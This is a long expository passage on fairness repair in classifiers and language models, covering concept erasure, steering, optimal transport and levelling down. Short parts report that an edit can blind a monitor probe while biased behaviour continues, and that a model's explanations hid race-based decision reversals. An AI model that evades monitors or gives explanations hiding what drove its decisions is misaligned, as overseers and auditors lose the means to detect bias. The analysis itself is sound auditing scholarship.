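An intervention gives better evidence than a correlation of whether a concept affects a model's decisions. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) trained three language models to give "women" and "men" equal probability as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. The models' decisions about credit, employment and income then became fairer in most settings, including after fine-tuning. This conflicts with Steed and colleagues' findings, though the models and methods differ. The training changed the models' weights and answers together, so the result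 doesn't show that erasing a concept from activations would have the same effect.

### Choosing a repair by its effect on decisions

Feldman and colleagues make the groups' data alike and expect fair decisions to follow. Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2019), in *Repairing without Retraining*, start from the decisions of a classifier that the user cannot change, such as one bought from a vendor. They look for a distribution of features under which that classifier would treat the worse-off group as well as the other.

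Giving one group the other group's distribution of features can make a classifier's errors more unequal. In one example with two yes-or-no features, the classifier says "yes" whenever the second is present. That feature goes with a true "yes" in the better-off group but with a true "no" in the worse-off group. Originally, 20 per cent of the worse-off group have the feature, and the group's false positive rate is 25.1 percentage points higher than the other group's. Giving the worse-off group the other's distribution raises the share with the feature to 50 per cent and widens the gap to 43.6 points, even though the features are now distributed identically in both groups and so reveal nothing about which group a person belongs to.

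Their method has three steps:

1. For each person in the worse-off group, estimate how much one more such person would increase the disparity. Call this ψ.
2. Multiply the person's weight by 1 − εψ, where ε is a small step size, draw a new sample using the weights, and repeat until the disparity stops falling.
3. Find the cheapest transport plan from the group's original distribution to the new one, and use it to change the features of new members of that group.

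The other group's records stay as they are. The plan can split one starting point between several destinations, so the repair sometimes assigns destinations at random.

The table shows logistic regression results on new cases. COMPAS contains records about criminal defendants. The gap is how many percentage points worse the named group does, and the AUROC is for that group.

| Data set and measure | Worse-off group | Gap before | Gap after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
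|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income, negative predictions | Women | 17.8 | −0.7 | 0.895 | 0.758 |
| Adult Income, false negatives | Women | 16.1 | 0.4 | 0.895 | 0.880 |
| Adult Income, false positives | Men | 9.8 | 0.2 | 0.829 | 0.714 |
| COMPAS, negative predictions | White | 7.9 | 1.8 | 0.704 | 0.667 |
| COMPAS, false negatives | White | 13.7 | 8.8 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| COMPAS, false positives | Non-white | 8.7 | −2.9 | 0.732 | 0.680 |

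Wang and colleagues call the effect on accuracy minor. That is fair for the false negatives, but the drop in AUROC from 0.895 to 0.758 is large.

Repairing data for a fixed classifier suits neural networks, because a network's later layers are also a classifier that the edit must leave unchanged. But the repair only works for that classifier, because it does not hide group membership. A different classifier could still use the repaired features to discriminate.

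### Editing race and gender in hiring models

Karvonen and Marks ran the closest test of fairness repair inside a language model, and they judged their edit by the decisions it produced. They took 111 real résumés from information technology workers and gave each a Black or White name and male or female pronouns. The model's task was to decide whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt also included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of principles.

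These instructions worked in the simple test but stopped working when Karvonen and Marks named Meta as the employer and added text about the company's culture from its careers page. The table gives the gap in interview rates in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. A positive figure means that Black or female candidates had the higher interview rate.

| Model | Race, simple | Race, Meta | Race, Meta, edited | Gender, Meta | Gender, Meta, edited | Change in MMLU |
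|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 6.8 | 2.4 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.7 | −3.7 |

The edit also reduced average race gaps from between 2.5 and 5.8 points to below 1 point when the employer was General Motors and the prompt asked for only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

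The reason the instructions failed is less clear. Commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still favoured Black and female candidates after the researchers deleted the passages praising diversity from Meta's page, and they did the same with a description of Palantir. Those passages might have encouraged the bias, but they don't seem to be its only cause.

The cut-off effect may explain part of the difference. Mistral accepted 87 per cent of candidates in the simple test and 40 per cent in the Meta test. If its scores are roughly normally distributed, a preference strong enough to cause the 11.6-point gap in the Meta test would cause a gap of about 6 points at the simple test's higher acceptance rate. The measured gap in the simple test was 1.9 points, so the added text probably also made Mistral rely more on race. Either way, the simple test was a poor guide to whether the model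 used race.

The models' explanations did not expose the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and none of its explanations mentioned either.

Race can probably still be read from the activations after the edit. Karvonen and Marks divide the difference between the group means in each unit by that unit's standard deviation, then flatten activations along the resulting direction, which can differ from the line between the means. If the means differ by 2 in each of two units with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the edit leaves differences of −0.4 and 0.8, which a linear probe could still use to tell the groups apart. The gaps in interview rates closed anyway, presumably because the edit removed most of the information about race that these models used in their decisions.

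The edit also changed decisions in ways that closing the gap between groups does not explain. In the Meta test, Gemma-3 12B interviewed 48 per cent of White candidates and 59 per cent of Black candidates before the edit, and 67 per cent of both after it. Mistral's rates went from 34 per cent for White candidates and 46 per cent for Black candidates to about 33 per cent for both. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but moving the groups towards each other should leave the overall rate between the two original rates. Setting the activations to a midpoint evidently does not produce decisions at the midpoint. When the prompt asked for the top 10 per cent, the edit raised Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate from 59 to 74 per cent, further from the requested rate.

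Averaging over four instructions also hides some variation. With one of them, the edited Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points, and with another it favoured men by 3.2. The larger gap is 12 decisions out of 222, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

### Bias that the answers do not show

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for bias in a model's internals that doesn't appear in its output. They averaged the model's activations on sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences typical of a beginner. The difference gives a direction, and an activation's position along it is the model's *expertise score* for the user.

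They then asked three small models 100 questions about each of 20 professions and added a remark such as "I'm a woman". Remarks about race and gender shifted the expertise score, in directions that varied between models, but hardly changed the reading level of the answers. Only remarks about income affected both measures. The evidence is mixed because a figure caption describes the race and gender differences as not significant. Reading level is also a crude measure, since an answer could be more condescending without using shorter words.

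Pushing activations along the expertise direction changed hiring decisions. Gemma-2-2B accepted 50 per cent of candidates without steering, 75 per cent with a push towards expertise and 25 per cent with a push away from it. This shows that the direction can affect decisions, but not that the model normally uses it. Fuentes and Mueller report that Llama-3-8B's hiring decisions relied on attributes other than the expertise score, yet a push away from expertise cut its acceptance rate from 95 to 41 per cent. A strong enough push may move activations to values they rarely take without steering.

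In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) report the reverse case, in which bias falls while the model still recognises the group. They asked Gemma-2-9B to match names and professions to demographic groups, and measured bias as the distance from assigning professions evenly to every group. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. With it, they switched off the 100 features per layer that contributed most to the model's answers on names. For race, the bias in its answers about professions fell by 34 per cent, while its accuracy on names fell by only 2 per cent.

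The features they switched off responded mostly to formal and technical language, not to explicit mentions of a group. If that is typical, erasing race itself would remove more than the task requires and might not change the biased behaviour. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026), however, concludes that adjusting a small set of identifiable neurons cannot fully control such behaviour.

### Steering against other methods, and its side effects

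Steering changes behaviour better than some alternatives and worse than others. Editing did better than written instructions in the hiring tests, but fine-tuning reduced toxicity more than LinEAS in larger models. On *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for making models bring a given concept into their answers, even simple baselines beat steering with sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly dispute this. When they used labelled data to choose which features to steer, the results came close to those of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The ranking therefore depends a good deal on how carefully someone picks the direction, and a poor result for one way of steering doesn't show that steering in general works poorly.

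A fair comparison also has to include side effects. *SteeringSafety* (2025) measures how steering one behaviour affects others. Steering a model's tendency to refuse requests changed nearly everything else the benchmark tests except reasoning, which changed by less than 2 per cent in every case. Reducing false statements usually had few side effects, but one version of this steering caused large changes in implicit bias and political views on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A developer who checks only reasoning or general knowledge after an edit would miss most of these side effects.

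*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) covers 67 behaviours on three models. Side effects were common and often asymmetric. For example, steering behaviour A could strengthen B, while steering B weakened A. The similarity between steering directions explained at most 23 per cent of the side effects. One likely reason is that similarity is measured at the edited layer, while the side effects arise in later layers. Two directions at right angles can still feed the same later unit. The study's method, which ranks the likely side effects and predicts their sign before anyone steers the model, forecast them much better than similarity did.

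Removing bias has side effects on both general abilities and other biases. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (Chandna, Bashir and Sen, 2025) found that removing the parts of GPT-2 and Llama 2 responsible for biased output also affected how well the models recognised names and judged grammar, because those tasks use some of the same parts. In Shan and Mueller's experiments, another way of choosing features raised race bias by more than 95 per cent. The successful edit for race made the answers more even for engineers and cashiers but still made them less even for janitors and carpenters.

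In these experiments, bias also increased on a question about education. Switching off the features that contributed most to the answers raised the measured bias by 75.5 per cent, because the model started to answer "Bachelor's degree" for most professions. This change would have passed a test that checked only whether the model had stopped relying on those features.

### When later layers rebuild the concept

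A concept removed at one layer may reappear in later ones. In the earlier example of four clusters, where two diagonally opposite clusters have the concept, LEACE changes nothing. The small network in the next layer can multiply the activation's two coordinates, and a linear probe can then detect the concept from the product.

A later layer could respond to the edit. If it boosts any unusually low score, removing an earlier boost triggers a new one. Someone who inspected only the edited layer would think the edit had worked, even though the model's output had changed little.

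This is why the LEACE procedure for whole networks fits an eraser at each layer in turn. Kumon and Yanaka used it in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* to test whether a small translation model relies on grammar. In the training data, phrases like "on the table" described only direct objects. In the test sentences, they described indirect objects, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat". The whole model translated 47 per cent of the test sentences correctly, and a part of it that they isolated by pruning translated 91 per cent correctly.

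Erasing information about where phrases begin and end brought the pruned model's accuracy almost to zero. Erasing information about which word depends on which did less damage in translation, so the pruned model apparently had another way to reach some of the answers. Such experiments are a more direct test than a probe of whether a model uses the information. But erasing information at every layer can harm a model for unrelated reasons, so a fall in accuracy is convincing only if erasing the same number of unrelated directions does much less harm.

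Karvonen and Marks edited every layer and every token, which leaves later layers less opportunity to rebuild information about race or gender. Their results therefore don't show how much rebuilding would have followed a smaller edit. To measure that, an engineer would have to edit one layer, train a fresh probe at each later layer, and compare the model's decisions.

### Erasing what a monitor reads

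Developers may also want to detect a concept that they are trying to suppress. A *monitor* is a probe that runs alongside the model and flags concepts such as deception or bias. If the edit gives every activation the same position along the direction that the monitor reads, the monitor never flags anything, even though the behaviour may continue through another direction.

If a firm flattened the expertise direction in its hiring model, every candidate would get the same expertise score. An audit based on that score would find no bias, whatever the model's acceptance rates were.

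A monitor can read the activation just before the edit, but this works only if no earlier layer has lost the concept. Running an unedited copy of the model in parallel avoids that problem but takes roughly twice the compute, and it shows what the original model would have represented, not what the edited one is doing. A new probe trained on the edited activations may find information about the concept that the edit left in. In hiring, written explanations can't replace these checks, because the biased models never mentioned race or gender in theirs. Comparing decisions on résumés that differ only in the candidate's apparent group still works, because the decisions remain visible after the edit.

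## Whether a repair holds on new data and alongside other edits

A repair that matches two groups exactly usually does so only on the data used to fit it. New data from the same groups has a slightly different distribution, and other edits can undo part of the match.

### An exact match on one sample

Suppose a firm repairs a test score using data from 100 women and 100 men. The repair matches ranks across the two groups, so equal numbers of these women and men pass at any pass mark. The firm chooses a mark that 40 of each pass, then applies the same repair to thousands of new applicants. The 40th best score among 100 women only roughly estimates the score that the top 40 per cent of all women reach, so the share of new women who pass typically differs from 40 per cent by about 5 percentage points. The same is true for men. In about one case in five, these errors push one group's pass rate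 below 80 per cent of the other's.

If only 5 in 100 pass, the typical error is about 2 points, which is large compared with 5. The two rates differ by at most about 2 points in roughly seven cases out of ten.

With many features, small errors add up just as weak proxies do. The 400 independent proxies described earlier allow someone to guess a person's sex correctly 98 per cent of the time. Suppose the firm shifts each group so that the sample means agree on every feature. Small gaps remain in the wider population, in random directions. If the features are normally distributed, then

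best accuracy on new records ≈ Φ(√(d / 2n))

where d is the number of features, n is the number of people sampled from each group, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

| People sampled per group | Best guess of sex on new records |
|---|---|
| 100 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 56% |

Correlations between the features don't change these figures. LEACE, which applies the same function to everyone, would do slightly better with 100 people per group, leaving a best guess of about 88 per cent.

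The formula also covers a steering vector, if toxic and civil activations are normally distributed with equal covariances. In a 2,304-unit layer of Gemma-2-2B, steering with a vector estimated from 300 toxic and 300 civil sentences would leave enough difference between the two groups for the best possible probe to be correct about 97 per cent of the time. Finding that probe would take many new labelled cases, and the model's later layers are unlikely to respond to the remaining difference, because its direction depends on which sentences happened to be sampled. The estimation error therefore matters most to an organisation that publishes its activations. TC-LEACE, for example, stopped linear attackers within each diagnosis on the X-rays used for fitting, but not on X-rays from new patients.

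### Repairing records that arrive later

Del Barrio and colleagues' joint repair assigns new values only to the records in the sample. An organisation could recompute the whole transport plan whenever someone applies, but this is slow and changes the repaired values of earlier applicants.

De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo (2025), in *A Proposal of Smooth Interpolation to Optimal Transport for Restoring Biased Data*, extend the plan to new records instead. For each group, their method works as follows:

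1. Compute the repaired value rᵢ of every training record xᵢ.
2. Find numbers ψᵢ such that, for each training record x, the quantity ⟨x, rᵢ⟩ − ψᵢ is largest for that record's own repaired value. Give a new record x whichever rᵢ makes this quantity largest.
3. Smooth the result, so that similar records receive similar values while the training records keep theirs.

With one feature, the method keeps everyone in order. With several features, it preserves the corresponding property of an optimal plan, which is that no exchange of destinations would lower the total squared distance. It requires each new person's group and assumes that the population has not changed. With 200 people in each group, repairing 80 new records took 0.17 seconds, compared with 7.4 seconds for recomputing the plan.

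The evidence that the repair makes decisions fairer is weaker. In a simulation with five features, the ratio of the groups' acceptance rates under logistic regression rose from 0.45 to 0.76, while accuracy fell from 82 to 75 per cent. The researchers repaired only the first feature, although the groups differed on all five, so even a perfect map might not have brought the ratio to 1.

They also repaired the loan amount in the German Credit data, with age as the protected attribute. The table gives the ratio of younger to older applicants' acceptance rates, averaged over ten test sets.

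| Classifier | No repair | Without smoothing | With smoothing | Smoothing only large loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Decision tree | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

De-Diego and colleagues recommend the last version for these data, because large loans are rare and the unsmoothed map is coarse there. But the ratios typically varied by about 0.1 between test sets, which is more than most differences in the table. Only 190 of the 1,000 people are in the younger group, or about 19 per test set, so one decision changes that group's acceptance rate by about 5 percentage points.

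Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Optimal Transport for Fairness*, address a different situation, in which an organisation has a large archive and a small set of records collected for designing the repair. They aim for independence from the protected attribute among people with the same value of some legitimate attribute, such as education. They treat each feature and each education level separately:

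1. Use the small set to estimate each group's distribution on a grid of evenly spaced values.
2. Compute the distribution halfway between the groups, and a transport plan from each group to it.
3. For each archive record, choose one of the two nearest grid values at random, favouring the nearer one. Then draw the repaired value at random from the destinations that the plan gives for that grid value.

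Drawing values at random instead of splitting records into weighted copies keeps the archive the same size, but two people with identical records can receive different values. Repairing one feature at a time makes estimation easier in high dimensions, but it leaves differences in how the features are correlated.

The table shows how far apart the groups' distributions were, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over both directions, which is zero when the distributions are identical. The simulation had 500 records in the small set and 5,000 in the archive. Adult Income, with gender as the protected attribute, had 10,000 records in the small set and 35,222 in the archive.

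| Feature | Small set, before | After | Archive, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated feature | 7.49 | 0.09 | 6.28 | 0.39 |
| Age | 1.11 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Weekly working hours | 2.70 | 0.53 | 1.31 | 0.37 |

In the simulation, the repair left about four times as much difference between the groups in the archive as in the small set. These figures are useful only for comparison, because the true divergence between the simulated groups before repair is 0.5. On the real data, the repair worked well for working hours but removed less than half of the age difference in the archive.

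The unrepaired Adult groups also looked twice as far apart in the small set as in the archive. Langbridge and colleagues see this as a sign that the data drifted. Sample size may be part of the reason, because the simulation had no drift and still gave a higher figure for the small set. Langbridge and colleagues did not train a classifier on the repaired archive, and they assume that its group labels are known or can be estimated accurately.

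Which records engineers use to fit an adjustment can matter as much as how many. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) gave each group its own pass marks on a finished model's scores. With a random forest that predicted students' grades, the gap in acceptance rates on new records was 0.235 before the adjustment. Pass marks fitted on the forest's own training records widened the gap to 0.363, while those fitted on records held back from training cut it to 0.007. The data cover only 395 students, so the exact figures mean little, but a medical data set of 15,830 records showed the same pattern. The forest had almost memorised its training records, so its scores on them were a poor guide to its scores on new people. A steering vector fitted on text that a model has memorised could have the same problem.

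### How much the results depend on the split

Researchers usually split a data set at random into training and test records. In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) examined how much this split affects the results by running each method on ten random splits of five data sets. One of the methods was Feldman and colleagues' repair, which three of the researchers had also worked on.

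In one study comparing fairness methods, the same method's fairness and accuracy varied widely between different splits of the data into training and test sets, and no method was both fairest and most accurate on every data set. When correcting for sex in the Adult Income data, one method had perhaps the best average balance of fairness and accuracy, but the wide variation in its fairness made it hard to prefer. The study recommends reporting results over several splits.

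In *FairPrep*, Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) found flaws in the code behind this comparison. The code used the test data to choose the fairness methods' settings, and it did not tune the ordinary classifiers that some of those methods rely on. They saw similar variation with default settings and concluded that a lack of tuning often causes it. Tuning also matters for methods that change the training itself. In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared seven of these methods and found that most performed about equally well once each had suitable settings.

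*Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark, supports Friedler and colleagues' main conclusion. Simson, Fabris and colleagues trained 5,440 models, using seven fairness methods and an ordinary classifier on 136 combinations of data set and protected attribute, with five splits each. The fairness methods again included Feldman and colleagues' repair. The methods' rankings changed from one combination to the next, and the methods often changed a score by 0.01 or less. How well the other features predicted the protected attribute helped explain the results for every method.

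Some of the variation comes from the models' predictions for individuals. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 101 random forests on resampled versions of the COMPAS records of criminal defendants. For nearly a quarter of defendants in the test set, the forests split about evenly on whether the person would reoffend, even though average error rates were similar across races. After accounting for this arbitrariness, the researchers found that error rates were nearly equal across groups on most standard data sets without any fairness method. This weakens claims that a method fixed unequal error rates on those data sets, but it has little bearing on parity, which concerns acceptance rates.

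German Credit is an especially unreliable data set. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that error estimates on it still varied a great deal after 1,001,000 models, and concludes that it has too few records to generalise reliably. Full repair made the classifier useless in Feldman and colleagues' experiment on German Credit, but the data set's unreliability is another reason to doubt that this usually happens.

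Some comparisons are more stable. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026), the differences between methods were larger than the variation between training runs on most data sets. But retraining with a different random seed is a weaker test than drawing a new sample of people.

A single split of the data can also mislead an auditor. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) tested models on 20 splits of COMPAS and Adult Income. For one small group, the difference in acceptance rates exceeded a fixed limit in about half the splits. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) suggests repeating a statistical test over many splits and comparing the median p-value with half the usual cut-off. This makes it harder to get the desired answer by choosing a particular split.

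Measured fairness also depends on the make-up of the test set. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compared test sets balanced across groups with random samples of the original data. Differences in acceptance rates were on average 138 per cent larger on the random samples, so a method that looks fair on a balanced test set may be less fair in use.

### Repairing for several attributes

An organisation may want to hide both sex and race. Repairing the data for each attribute separately can miss differences between their combinations. Suppose White women and Black men average 60 on a test, White men and Black women average 40, and all four groups are the same size. Men and women then both average 50, as do Black and White people, so equalising the means by sex or by race leaves the scores unchanged.

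One repair can also undo another. Suppose being male adds 10 points to a score and being White adds 10. Suppose also that 40 per cent of applicants are White men, 40 per cent are Black women, 10 per cent are White women and 10 per cent are Black men. Men then average 18 points and women 2.

| Step | Men's average | Women's average |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 18 | 2 |
| After equalising the means by sex | 10 | 10 |
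| After then equalising the means by race | 8.1 | 11.9 |

The second repair adds points to Black applicants' scores. Most Black applicants in this example are women, so the scores again contain information about sex.

Using LEACE twice on the same layer avoids this problem. The second eraser applies the same linear function to everyone, so groups that had equal mean activations after the first erasure still have equal means after the second. But the eraser must treat each combination of sex and race as its own category to remove differences like the one between White women and White men in the first example.

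Feldman and colleagues repaired the Adult Income data for race and sex together, which reduced accuracy about as much as the more damaging of the two single repairs. On the same data, Friedler and colleagues found that correcting for both attributes gave a ratio of acceptance rates between the ratios from correcting for each alone. These results may not hold on a smaller data set or with more attributes, since five yes-or-no attributes already split the data into 32 groups.

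Small groups also make the results hard to measure. Narla's COMPAS test set included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. With logistic regression, the adjustment appeared to widen the largest gap between racial groups from 0.545 to 0.714. But among groups with at least 30 members, it narrowed the largest gap from 0.385 to 0.187.

### Fair parts in an unfair system

In *Fairness Under Composition* (2018), Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento showed that systems built from fair components can be unfair. Suppose an employer bids to show an online job advertisement to half of all women and half of all men. A maternity-wear shop, which has a legitimate reason to target women, outbids the employer for 40 per cent of the women and none of the men. The job advertisement then reaches 30 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men, although the employer treated both groups alike.

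The same thing can happen inside one firm, as in the earlier example of two tests that were each fair alone but not when the firm combined them.

Repairing the features jointly solves the firm's problem, but it doesn't protect against information added from elsewhere. If two hospitals each published properly repaired records of the same patients, the two sets combined could still reveal the attribute that each had hidden.

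### Edits at several layers

Edits to a network's layers are also parts of a larger system. AcT and the LEACE procedure for whole networks fit each edit after applying the earlier ones, which avoids correcting the same difference repeatedly but makes the edits depend on one another. Suppose toxic text has a value of 4 along some direction, civil text has a value of 0, and three layers pass these values on unchanged. The first edit subtracts 4 from toxic text, so the other two have no difference left to correct.

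If another engineer later adds an edit near the input that halves the gap, toxic text reaches the old edit at 2 and the old edit moves it to −2. Removing an early edit leaves part of the gap open, because the later edits are too small to close it alone. Changing any edit is therefore a reason to refit all the edits after it.

Steering for two behaviours at the same layer can also overshoot. If the two steering vectors have equal length and are 60 degrees apart, adding both moves the activations 1.5 times as far as intended along each.

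### New prompts and further training

A larger sample reduces sampling error, but it doesn't help if new inputs differ in kind from the ones used to fit an edit. For example, a concept's direction might differ in another language. If it differs by 30 degrees, an edit that flattens activations along the original direction leaves half the difference between the means.

Karvonen and Marks' hiring edit passed a fairly demanding test of this sort, since it worked for two employers and for cues, such as colleges, that were not used to fit it. But these tests were all about hiring, so they are weaker evidence that the edit would work in, say, a conversation about medical treatment. Singh and colleagues' edits for toxic text did less well, perhaps because they were fitted on complete sentences but applied to unfinished ones as the model wrote.

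Further training alters the weights that produce the activations, so an edit fitted beforehand may act on the wrong direction, even if the prompts stay the same. Fairness gains from methods that change the weights themselves mostly survived fine-tuning in Arzaghi and colleagues' experiments, but not in Steed and colleagues'. Refitting the edit after training takes comparatively little work, since it needs only new activations from labelled examples. An edit offers no lasting protection against someone who controls the model and wants to restore the old behaviour.

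## Choosing what the groups are moved towards

Optimal transport finds the smallest change that makes two groups alike, but someone still has to decide whether they should be alike and which of them should change. Choosing the target distribution settles both questions, often without discussion.

### Three targets for the same test scores

In Feldman and colleagues' admissions example, women's scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. Suppose the groups are the same size and the school admits everyone who scores at least 550. It could move both groups' scores to a distribution midway between the two, or move the men's scores to match the women's distribution. It could also choose a target from outside the data. If its teachers judge that about 31 per cent of applicants of either sex could complete the course, the school could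 admit that share by moving both groups' scores to a distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100.

| Target | Woman with 750 | Man with 500 | Women admitted | Men admitted | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 750 | 500 | 50% | 0.1% | 0 |
| The middle | 625 | 625 | 16% | 16% | 6,250 |
| The women's distribution | 750 | 750 | 50% | 50% | 12,500 |
| The teachers' target | 700 | 700 | 31% | 31% | 7,500 |

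Moving both groups to the middle changes the data least, but it cuts the share of all applicants admitted from 25 to 16 per cent. Moving the women down to the men's distribution would change the data by 12,500, as much as moving the men up, and would admit almost nobody.

The target matters here because the pass mark is fixed. If the school instead admitted the top quarter of applicants, it would admit the same people after any of these repairs, the top quarter of each sex. A network's later layers are more like a fixed pass mark, since they respond to an activation's position, not its rank.

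Langbridge and colleagues describe the midpoint between two groups as a widely adopted target. In *Matching Code and Law*, Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann (2017) argue for the barycentre because it doesn't impose a privileged group's distribution on everyone else and because, as they prove, it preserves the most usefulness for the decision maker. But they define usefulness as closeness to the original scores, which is no advantage when those scores are biased.

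For a model that already exists, *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants* suggests moving the groups towards the distribution of the model's own training data, to preserve its performance. That also seems a natural choice when editing a neural network's internals, because the later layers can't adapt to a new target distribution.

### Whether the measured difference is real

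Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities that a decision should depend on, such as ability, from what an organisation can measure, such as a test score. They call these the *construct space* and the *observed space*. Nobody can see the construct space, so every fairness method relies on an assumption about it. They describe two such *worldviews*:

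- **What you see is what you get.** The measurements are accurate, so the difference between any two people in the observed space is within a small amount ε of their real difference.
- **We're all equal.** The groups barely differ in the qualities that matter, so the Wasserstein distance between any two groups in the construct space is less than ε.

There are sometimes good reasons to distrust a measurement. Friedler and colleagues cite research finding that verbal questions on the SAT, a US college admissions test, work differently for African American students. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of a group whose members are more likely to be arrested for the same crime, so that arrest records exaggerate how often they reoffend.

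A method that suits one worldview does harm if the other is true. If the women in the admissions example really are better prepared, full repair leads to some of them being rejected in favour of less prepared men. Leaving the scores alone when the test is at fault means rejecting men who are as able as the women who get in. The scores alone don't show which worldview is true. Students' later grades might help, but they may share the test's bias. Both worldviews can also be wrong, because a biased test can exaggerate a real difference.

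Friedler and colleagues also allow "we're all equal" to be read as a moral claim, which no measurement could refute. On this reading, the groups may really differ in preparation, but the school should ignore the difference when admitting applicants because its cause, such as a poor local school, was outside their control.

Even someone who is sure that the groups are equal has to choose a target. The correct target is the women's distribution if the test understates men's ability, and the men's if it overstates women's. A target halfway between the two is correct only if the test understates men's ability by as much as it overstates women's.

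### A parameter between the two worldviews

Zehlike and colleagues let the user take a position between the worldviews. If T is the optimal transport map from a group's scores to the barycentre, the new score is

T^θ(x) = (1 − θ) x + θ T(x)

This is geometric repair with θ instead of λ. No repair (θ = 0) fits the "what you see is what you get" worldview, and full repair (θ = 1) fits "we're all equal". If the groups' distributions differ only by a shift, one can think of θ as the share of the gap that comes from faulty measurement.

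In their example, a college admits the top half of applicants. The lower group's scores run from 0 to 0.5 and the higher group's from 0.5 to 1, so without repair the college admits only the higher group. If the scores are spread evenly within each group, someone who blames the test for half the gap would choose θ = 1/2, and the college would admit 25 per cent of the lower group and 75 per cent of the higher group. Meeting the 80 per cent rule would require a θ of about 0.89. Someone who sincerely believes the test is responsible for only part of the gap can therefore choose a repair that leaves admission rates far from equal.

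The method also worked less well in practice than in theory. Zehlike and colleagues simulated scores for 100,000 people in six groups, ranked them all, and checked how long a shortlist had to be before each disadvantaged group had at least 80 per cent of its fair share of places.

| Group | θ = 0 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least disadvantaged of the three | 53,000 | 46,000 | 5,000 |
| Middle | 64,000 | 60,000 | 27,000 |
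| Most disadvantaged | 95,000 | 93,000 | 91,000 |

At θ = 1 every group should have its fair share even on short lists, but the most disadvantaged group gained almost nothing. The researchers say that the algorithm works poorly for groups that are small or vary little. Ties may also have contributed, because the scores were whole numbers between 3 and 88.

They recommend a high θ when the data are suspect and for decisions that shape people's future, such as college admissions and access to housing. They suggest a lower θ for decisions that mainly reward past performance, and tentatively include job applications among these. Including job applications seems doubtful, since a job affects someone's future about as much as a college place does.

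A high θ can also hurt the group it was meant to help. If a usually disadvantaged group scores above the barycentre, the repair lowers its scores, as it does for the women in the admissions example. Zehlike and colleagues therefore advise checking how each group scored, and they allow a different θ for each group.

### The levelling-down objection

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object that fairness methods often achieve equality by making people worse off. Their argument has four premises:

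1. Measures such as parity require equal rates but leave the level open. A classifier that accepts nobody has parity.
2. Among the solutions with equal rates, developers choose the most accurate, which usually lowers the better-off group's rate as well as raising the other's.
3. When the rate measures something valuable that isn't scarce, the better-off group's loss helps nobody.
4. A loss that helps nobody needs a special justification, and developers rarely give one.

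Their main example is a model that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients. Suppose it detects 60 per cent of future cancers in Black patients and 80 per cent in white patients. The developers raise the rate for Black patients to 70 per cent by flagging more uncertain cases, but going further would cause too many false alarms. They would then have to lower the rate for white patients to 70 per cent to make the two equal. That would miss another 100 cancers for every 1,000 white patients who develop the disease, without benefiting any Black patients.

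Nobody disputes that parity requires equal rates without specifying what the rate should be. The claim about accuracy also has good support. A model loses the least accuracy when developers change its least certain predictions, and both groups contain some of those. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from two popular fairness toolkits, and in both cases it equalized the groups partly by lowering the better-off group's rate. They acknowledge that this result alone doesn't show that the better-off group's loss was avoidable.

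The claim that the loss helps nobody is wrong when places are scarce. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes levelling down caused by limited resources from levelling down added by a fairness method. If the school in the admissions example has places for a quarter of its applicants, the women's admission rate has to fall from 50 to 25 per cent for the men's to rise to 25 per cent. The further drop to 16 per cent is avoidable, because the school could lower its pass mark. The claim is also weaker if the advantage came from a measurement error. Correcting an inflated test score takes away nothing the applicant had earned, whereas a missed cancer harms the patient whatever caused the gap.

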